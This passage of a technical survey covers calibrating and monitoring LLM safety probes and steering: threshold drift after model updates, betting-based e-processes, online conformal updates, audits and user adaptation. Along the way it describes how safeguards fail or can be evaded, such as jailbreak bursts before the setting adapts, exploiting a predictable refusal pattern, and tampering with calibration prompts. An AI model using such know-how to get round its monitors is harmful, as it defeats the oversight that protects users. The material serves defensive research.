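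The evidence that some models need a stronger intervention is weak. Only Llama showed this reliably, and its interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding very high coefficients. The chat prompt also contained an instruction about complying that the agent prompt lacked, and this difference may have caused part of the shifts.

### When the model itself changes

A probe reads a model's activations, so updating the model can change the probe's scores even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the updated model.

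The study has 18 cases because two of the updates appear with two sets of prompts. In the first nine cases, the update usually replaced a base model, trained only to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version. In the other nine, the update was a newer release of an instruction-tuned model or a single step in such a model's training. To reduce the influence of any one calibration set, Shire and Kim averaged results across 1,000 random divisions of the safe prompts into calibration and test sets, with five versions of each probe.

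The false-intervention rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version replaced its base model. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and no other case had a larger AUROC change in either direction. The table compares some of the updates.

| Update | False-intervention rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, before | Harmful prompts caught, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
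|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Tülu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |
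| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

*The ratios are averages over the random divisions, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the average rates.*

In the ten cases where false interventions doubled or more, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, as it would with a lower cut-off. The change in the last row is more dangerous. After a routine version update of Mistral, the probe flagged far fewer safe prompts, but its detection of harmful prompts fell by half. A developer who watched only complaints about refusals would have seen an improvement.

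A smaller model update can push a fixed threshold's error rate further from its target than a larger one. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral's base model themselves, on either general instructions or safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF). After 25 training steps, the false-intervention rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety data. Longer training did not increase the damage. They trained each version only once, so the exact ratios could vary, but safety training clearly doesn't protect a probe's threshold.

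A looser target did not reliably help. The error rate at least doubled in five cases when the threshold was set for 5%, compared with ten at 1%. But the looser target did worse on another test, for whether the error exceeded the ordinary uncertainty of calibration. Among seven updates tested on the same set of prompts, that test detected damage in six at the 5% target and two at the 1% target. Shire and Kim don't know why the two tests disagree.

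The ten-in-eighteen figure probably overstates the risk of a routine update. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine cases, where few of the updates resemble what a developer would install in a running product, and where the instruction-tuned models were given prompts without the chat formatting used in their training. Three thresholds failed in the other nine cases, but the outcome there depended on which tokens the probe read. When it read only the last position of the formatted prompt, no false-intervention rate doubled, but two further thresholds became too lenient.

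### Why the rate moves, and how to check it without new labels

Most of the change follows from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the safe prompts' scores. If an update moves the mean from μ₀ to μ₁ and the standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, Shire and Kim's model replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold.

Suppose the safe scores follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold flags 9.2%. If the standard deviation also grows by a fifth, it flags 13.5%. The flagged share rises this much because far more safe prompts originally lie just below the threshold than above it.

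This model predicted the change in the false-intervention rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, counting several layers separately for each update in the second group. In most of these cases, the rate had barely changed. In the 22 where it had changed more, the model's prediction was within that factor 17 times, compared with nine for a version that ignored the change in spread.

The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the safe prompts used for calibration, runs them through the updated model, and computes

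estimated ratio = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where T is the threshold and Z follows a standard bell curve. An estimate of 2 or more, or of one half or less, triggers an alarm. Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer. "Damaged" means that the rate on separate test prompts had at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check after an update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
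|---|---|---|
| Has AUROC fallen by 0.05, or below 0.70? | 1.9% | 100% |
| Has the distribution of safe scores changed in any way? | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Does the estimated ratio show a twofold change? | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Has the count of stored safe prompts above T doubled or halved? | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC check, which uses criteria from an earlier benchmark of such probes, missed nearly all the damage and flagged none of the 18 main cases. The general test for a changed distribution raised alarms after almost half of the harmless updates. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the bell-curve estimate and is easier to explain.

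Neither check measures how often the probe misses harmful prompts. To measure that on the updated model, the developer also has to rerun stored examples labelled harmful.

### Resetting the threshold after an update

If the rate has moved, the developer can choose a new threshold from the same scores. Shire and Kim left the probe unchanged, passed 1,000 stored safe prompts through each updated model, and again set the threshold to flag 1% of them. In all nine cases of the first group, the average false-intervention rate on test prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Fresh safe prompts worked equally well.

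The reset restores the false-intervention rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update. In most other cases, it caught about as many as before, or more.

This reset leaves no margin for sampling error, so it has no high-probability guarantee. A developer who wants that guarantee can apply the Neyman-Pearson rule to the new scores. For the guarantee to cover all updates together, the developer should divide δ by the number of updates they expect to make.

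The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. Resetting a threshold on Dolly prompts after a model update would probably reproduce the fault that Tehabsim and colleagues found without an update. The developer has to keep the prompts as well as their scores, because the old model's scores no longer apply to the new one. The developer must also protect the prompts and the source of updates from tampering, which can weaken a safeguard without triggering these checks.

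Resetting the threshold using unlabelled live traffic is riskier. Shire and Kim chose the new threshold so that the same share of traffic exceeded it as before the update. This worked while harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic. When they rose to 5%, the method raised the threshold to keep the number of flags constant. On one of the two prompt sets, the probe then caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts.

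The researchers also tried translating the new model's activations back into the old model's, to keep the probe and its threshold unchanged. The AUROC stayed high, but the false-intervention rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case with one kind of translation, and in about half the cases with another. A developer who uses this method still has to measure the false-intervention rate at the threshold.

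Resetting a probe for a new model only requires running the stored prompts through that model once, but recalibrating a steering coefficient requires generating and labeling new replies.

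## Watching and resetting a safeguard after deployment

Rerunning stored prompts can show that a model update has moved a threshold, but only labels on live cases can show that users have changed or that attackers have found a new method. A developer uses those labels to detect that the error rate has passed its limit, with few false alarms however long the monitoring lasts, and to change the setting so that the error rate returns to the limit. These two tasks need different methods.

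### Betting against the limit

Suppose reviewers label harmful requests as they come in, and the developer wants an alarm if the missed-harm rate rises above 5%. Repeating an ordinary test won't work, because someone who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for a year will almost certainly see at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed (Farran, 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*).

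An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the developer can check after every case without raising the chance of a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build one from bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each case that the risk is above α. Case i multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + b_i(L_i − α)

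where L_i is the loss and b_i is the size of the bet. The bet can depend on earlier cases but not on the current one, and it must lie between 0 and 1/α so that the money never goes negative.

If the expected loss on each case, given everything that came before, is at most α, then the expected multiplier is at most 1 for any bet. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The developer raises an alarm if the money reaches that level. Because the bound holds over all future cases, the developer can check as often as they like.

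With α = 5% and δ = 5%, the alarm sounds at $20. If the gambler always bets 2, a miss multiplies the money by 2.9 and a catch multiplies it by 0.9. At a true miss rate of 5%, the money stays the same on average, since 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.

| Harmful requests labelled | Misses so far | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | $1.71 |
| 14 | 2 | $2.38 |
| 17 | 3 | $5.58 |
| 24 | 3 | $2.67 |
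| 25 | 4 | $7.74 |
| 31 | 5 | $13.25 |
| 35 | 6 | $28.02 |

*Invented sequence, for illustration only.*

The alarm sounds at the 35th request. An ordinary binomial test would have rejected the 5% limit at the 25th, but it would be valid only if the developer had decided in advance to look once, at that point. The alarm is somewhat slower because it allows the developer to look at any time.

The size of the bet also affects the speed. With a bet of 2, the alarm takes roughly 50 labelled requests if the true rate is 15%, and roughly 300 if it is 10%. Timans and colleagues let the bet follow the data:

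b = (m − α) / (v + (m − α)²)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far, and b stays between 0 and 1/(2α). At a true rate of 15% this formula settles near 0.7, and the alarm takes roughly 70 requests. For rare errors, a developer may do better with a fixed bet suited to the rate that would worry them most.

A fixed bet is slow to detect a rise in risk after a long quiet period, because the gambler has lost nearly everything by then. After 1,000 requests at a true rate of exactly 5%, a rise to 15% would typically take another 720 requests to detect. Farran's remedy is to add a new gambler at every step. Gambler t starts with 1/(t(t + 1)) dollars. These stakes add up to one dollar, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds for the gamblers' combined money. A gambler who joins at the 1,000th request starts with about a millionth of a dollar, but needs only about 250 more requests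 to reach $20 alone. Timans and colleagues instead base their estimates on a sliding window of recent cases, which reacts faster but can raise more false alarms.

Timans and colleagues tested their monitor with a 10% limit on the error rate and δ = 10%. In one experiment, the share of images unlike those the model was trained on rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. Raising an alarm whenever the running error rate passed 10% gave too many false alarms. All the betting methods kept false alarms within the allowed rate, and of these, the one that multiplies its bets had the shortest delays. The results were the same for satellite images taken over several years, where the error rate dipped before it rose, and for readings from a wearing ship turbine.

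Each candidate threshold had its own monitor. As conditions worsened, the monitors gradually rejected thresholds until none was left, a sign that the model needs updating. A threshold that has triggered no alarm isn't certified as safe, because its risk may already be too high while the evidence is still building up.

### Detecting any change, or only a harmful one

A monitor can also look for changes in the data rather than test a limit. A conformal test martingale ranks each new case's score among earlier scores and places simulated bets on the ranks. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The change may be harmless. On medical spending data, such a monitor raised an alarm after a shift that had made the system's prediction intervals more reliable.

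*WATCH* avoids many of these alarms by reweighting the earlier cases to match the new mix of inputs. It raises an alarm if the reweighting fails, either because the inputs have become too different from the earlier cases or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. A second monitor tracks only the inputs and helps distinguish the two causes. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the inputs probably haven't changed but the outcomes have.

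The researchers compared WATCH with an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly. The table shows how many cases each needed, on average over 200 runs, to detect a harmful change. Under the stricter criterion, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Under the looser one, false alarms are at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

| Data | Strict: WATCH | Strict: error tracking | Looser: WATCH | Looser: error tracking |
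|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict criterion, WATCH raised an alarm more than three times as fast as error tracking. Most of that advantage disappeared under the looser criterion, and the two methods were equally fast on the bicycle data. The strict version of error tracking is probably slower because it needs a separate sample to bound the original error rate. WATCH was no faster than the unweighted martingale, so the reweighting helps by preventing needless alarms.

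These monitors detect change, while the e-process for a limit tests whether the error rate exceeds that limit. WATCH can raise an alarm while the missed-harm rate is still below a 5% limit, and it can raise none if the rate was 8% from the first day. A developer who has promised a limit needs the e-process, and can add a monitor like WATCH as an early warning.

### Adjusting the setting after every label

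Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 to skip detection and correct the system a little after every outcome. Their rule adjusts the target error level. A later version, which Timans and colleagues describe, moves the setting itself. In terms of missed harm,

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + γ(L_t − α)

where γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.1, each miss raises λ by 0.095 and each catch lowers it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels 19 catches, and λ can stay level only if the safeguard misses one harmful request in 20.

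The bound on the long-run error needs no probability at all. Adding up the updates over T requests gives

average error = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ_1)/(γT)

Suppose that λ = 1 means refusing everything. The safeguard then can't miss, so λ can only fall, and it never climbs above 1 + γ. The average error is therefore at most

α + (1 + γ − λ_1)/(γT)

Starting from λ = 0.5, the average is at most 5.6% over 1,000 requests and 5.06% over 10,000, even if an attacker knows the current setting and picks each request to defeat it. This bound requires only that the top setting prevent every miss, so it also applies to a steering coefficient if the developer replaces the top of its range with outright refusal. But if stronger steering below that point doesn't reduce misses, the rule will keep raising the coefficient until the assistant refuses everyone.

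The average missed-harm rate can hide bursts of harm. Suppose λ starts at 0.6 and the safeguard catches 100 easy requests in a row, which lowers λ to 0.1. An attacker with a strong jailbreak could then succeed on the next ten requests before λ passes 1. The missed-harm rate is 9% over all 110 requests but 100% over the last ten. Each success also makes the safeguard stricter for everyone else. A smaller step size makes the setting steadier but slower to respond. With γ = 0.01, the same attacker could succeed 48 times.

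The rule also doesn't limit the chance of an error on the next request. A safeguard that repeatedly refused 19 requests and then allowed one would meet the 5% limit on average, but anyone who knew the pattern could get an answer to a harmful request every time by saving it for the twentieth request.

### What weighting the past adds

A developer might hope to prevent bursts by setting the threshold from past prompts that resemble the current one. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested this idea. The method predicts an upper limit for each response's risk score and counts an error when the score exceeds it. It gives similar past prompts more weight, uses recent prompts when the current one looks unfamiliar, and applies the update of Gibbs and Candès. The paper proves that the long-run bound is the same for every choice of weights, so any benefit must appear in the period after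 a change.

The method showed little benefit over a plain window of recent prompts. In simulated streams with a 10% error limit, the error rate after a change was 9.0% for the method and 8.8% for a plain window with the same update. Without the update, the method's error rate was 21.4%. On GPT-2's responses to prompts of varying toxicity, the error rate was 9.5% for the method, 10.0% for the plain window, and 9.3% for a longer window. At equal strictness, the method differed from plain windows by at most 0.55 percentage points on average in every experiment. DtACI, which combines several step sizes, did as well or better in most experiments.

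The weights did remove the need to choose a window length. The best window was the shortest in the simulations and the longest on the toxicity data, and a developer can't know in advance which will suit a new stream. The weighted method performed like an average window in both. For most developers, a plain window with the online update, or DtACI, is a sensible first choice.

### When nobody sees the error

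In those experiments, the system received the true risk score after every response. A deployed safeguard gets far less feedback. Reviewers read only a small share of conversations, often days later, and if the safeguard blocks an answer before the model writes it, nobody can tell whether the answer would have been harmless.

Random audits are the most dependable remedy. Requests chosen purely at random have the same error rate, on average, as the rest, so the developer can run the e-process on them alone. To check for false interventions, the developer can let the model write some of the blocked answers and show them only to reviewers. Reviewing only user complaints or flagged conversations doesn't work, because most missed harm produces neither. If the developer audits suspicious requests more often, it must divide each loss by that request's chance of being audited to keep the estimate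 unbiased.

Detection through audits is slow when harm is rare. If 1% of requests are harmful and reviewers read a random 1% of traffic, collecting the 50 labelled harmful requests required in the earlier example would take about 500,000 requests.

Late labels delay an alarm by as long as they take to arrive. They also weaken the online update. If each label arrives 200 harmful requests late, the safeguard may miss another 200 before the setting changes, which raises the bound on total misses by 200.

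*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a system that either answers a question or says that it doesn't know. Users rate only the answers they receive. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a player sees only the payout of the machine they chose. For each question, the system picks a confidence threshold at random, favouring thresholds that have done well.

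The system can use one user rating to evaluate many thresholds. Suppose its confidence in an answer is 0.7 and it drew a threshold of 0.4. It answers, and the user's rating applies to every threshold up to 0.7, because each would have led to the same answer. If it had drawn 0.8 and stayed silent, it would have observed the loss from withholding the answer, which applies to every threshold above 0.7. The method divides each observed loss by roughly the chance of observing it, so that rarely tested thresholds still get a fair estimate.

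Lee and colleagues prove that the number of errors beyond the limit grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's past behaviour. With 100 thresholds, sharing the feedback improves the main term of the underlying bound by a factor of about ten.

This method suits factual errors better than dangerous requests. Someone who asks for a nerve agent recipe and gets one will probably give it a good rating. Because the method chooses thresholds at random, the system also sometimes delivers an answer that a stricter threshold would have withheld. A developer who wants to use the method against missed harm should have trusted reviewers rate the answers and test the random thresholds on answers that no user receives.

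### Filling gaps with predicted labels

A model can predict the losses that reviewers haven't checked, and the audits can then correct its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to monitoring. The basic estimate is

average predicted loss on all cases + average of (true loss − predicted loss) on audited cases

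If an AI judge finds missed harm in 3.0% of all harmful requests, audits can be used to correct that estimate. If the judge finds missed harm in 3.1% of the audited requests and reviewers find it in 4.6%, adding the 1.5-point difference to 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. This removes the judge's bias if the audited requests are chosen at random. If the judge is accurate, the estimate is also more precise than one based on the audits alone.

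Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, build an e-process for this situation. For each unlabelled case, a second model predicts a set of possible losses. The gambler assumes the lowest loss in the set and pays a penalty for the chance that the set is wrong. With bets of the kind described above, this amounts to

1 + b(lowest plausible loss − α − error rate of the sets)

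so the sets' error rate adds to the limit. If α is 5% and the sets are wrong 10% of the time, the gambler makes money only when clearly identified errors exceed about 15% of cases. The method therefore needs a very accurate second model if the limit is tight.

Csillag and colleagues tested the new e-process on forest-cover data, with a model that received only occasional labels. When they made the cases progressively harder, it detected the rise in error much sooner than an e-process that used the labelled cases alone, and it rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. A harm judge may do worse on a new jailbreak than a forest-cover model does on harder terrain, because the judge and the safeguard may both miss the jailbreak. Detecting that the judge's sets had become unreliable would then depend on the occasional labels.

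### When users adapt to the safeguard

A safeguard can change the requests it receives. If an assistant starts refusing one wording, users try another, so data collected at one setting don't show what would happen at a different one. Researchers call it performativity when a system's decisions change the data it uses for later decisions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start at a setting so strict that it makes no errors, and relax it in steps. At each step they collect new labelled data under the current setting λ_now, and move to the smallest λ for which

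observed loss at λ + sampling margin + τ(λ_now − λ) ≤ α

The last term accounts for users' reactions. It assumes that these reactions can raise the risk by at most τ for each unit the setting is relaxed. The developer can't estimate τ from the first data set and has to choose it based on knowledge of the users.

Suppose the current setting is λ = 0.9, the limit is 5%, the sampling margin is 1.5 percentage points, and τ is 0.1, which adds an allowance of one point for each 0.1 change in λ. At λ = 0.8, an observed loss of 2% gives 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5%, which passes. At λ = 0.7, an observed loss of 2.6% gives 2.6 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.1%, which fails. The developer deploys 0.8, waits for users to react, and collects new data there. The allowance for moving to 0.7 is then one point instead of two.

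The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to matter. Li and colleagues divide δ by the largest possible number of steps, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every deployed setting meets the limit and the last one isn't much stricter than necessary.

They tested the method on credit applications, simulating applicants who could lower their predicted risk of default by 0.3 whenever that would win automatic approval. The system made an error when it approved someone who later fell seriously behind on payments. With 2,000 applications per step and δ = 10%, the final risk stayed within the limit whenever τ was at least as large as the theory required, and for some smaller values too. Larger values of τ made the steps smaller and more numerous.

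The 30% limit was loose. It was a share of all applicants, and half the applicants in the data set were bad risks, so the system could approve 60% of the bad risks and still meet the limit. The simulated applicants also reacted simply and gradually, as the method assumes. Users who learn to rephrase a refused question may react that way too, but a newly published jailbreak can raise the risk sharply while the setting stays the same.

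### When the monitored scores depend on one another

A system that keeps adapting can also undermine its own monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. A small add-on corrected the forecasts as outcomes arrived, and a statistical test called a conformal test martingale monitored the same errors for signs of trouble.

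The martingale's guarantee requires exchangeable scores, and overlapping outcomes broke that assumption. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes and had nearly the same error. In a simulation where nothing changed, the monitor raised a false alarm in two or three of 60 runs when forecasts shared no outcomes, which is about what a 5% guarantee allows. It raised one in 58 or 59 of 60 runs when outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a system that didn't adapt.

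The problem also occurred without adaptation. On real data, the errors of unmodified forecasting models triggered the alarm in all 45 runs. But adaptation could cause false alarms by itself. In a simulation without overlap or change, an add-on that was still learning the size of its own errors triggered the alarm in all 60 runs.

Adaptation could also hide a real change. After a lasting shift, a detector monitoring the original model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs. The same detector raised no alarms on the corrected errors, because the correction had compensated for the shift before it could be detected.

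These results come from forecasting, but a safeguard monitor can easily have the same fault. If its daily score is the refusal rate over the past seven days, consecutive scores share six days of data. The developer should feed each case to the monitor only once and keep scoring some traffic with the original, frozen safeguard so that adaptation can't hide a change.

The e-process for a limit doesn't need exchangeability, but related cases can also make its alarms misleading. If one user sends 20 versions of a working jailbreak, each miss makes the next one more likely. An alarm is correct because the risk on those requests is above the limit, but the average risk across all users may still be within it. A developer who cares about that average can sample one request per user for the monitor.

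### After an alarm

The response to an alarm can do more damage than the fault that caused it. In the forecasting study, an alarm made the system discard part of what it had learned and relearn quickly from the latest data. After one brief disturbance in the weather data, this response sent the forecasts out of control in every run for two of the three models. Across all tests with immediate feedback, the full response led to 60 such failures in 450 runs, compared with one failure without the reset.

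A language-model developer should choose the fallback before deployment and test it like any other setting. For a harm score, the fallback can be a lower cut-off. For steering, where a stronger coefficient may miss more harmful cases, it should be either a coefficient already certified with a wide margin or outright refusal. Applying the fallback only to the affected topic limits disruption to other users and gives attackers less reason to set off alarms on purpose.

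The developer then needs fresh labels. The cases that set off the alarm overstate the error rate, because the alarm went off when misses had accumulated, and older cases may predate the change. Farran estimates when the change began by trying every possible starting point and picking the one after which the ranks look least random. The developer can then leave cases from before that date out of any new calibration set.

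Each recalibration also uses up part of δ. A developer who doesn't know how many there will be can assign δ/(k(k + 1)) to the k-th calibration, since these shares never total more than δ. With a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the first calibration needs at least 72 harmful prompts, the second 94, the third 107 and the tenth 151. The minimum thus grows fairly slowly as calibrations are added, as long as each one uses new prompts.

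The monitor also needs a limit on its own errors. Each time the gambler restarts with one dollar after an alarm, there is a new chance of δ of a false alarm. If the monitor will run for several years, the developer may prefer to set the average time between false alarms instead. With 50 labelled cases a day, an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms is 400 days.

When a new setting passes calibration, the developer can move towards it in the small steps that Li and colleagues use, collecting fresh labels at each step. This takes longer than switching at once. However, users and attackers will have adapted to the fallback by then, and a direct switch would rely on data collected before they react to the new setting. Each step that involves a new test also needs its own share of δ.
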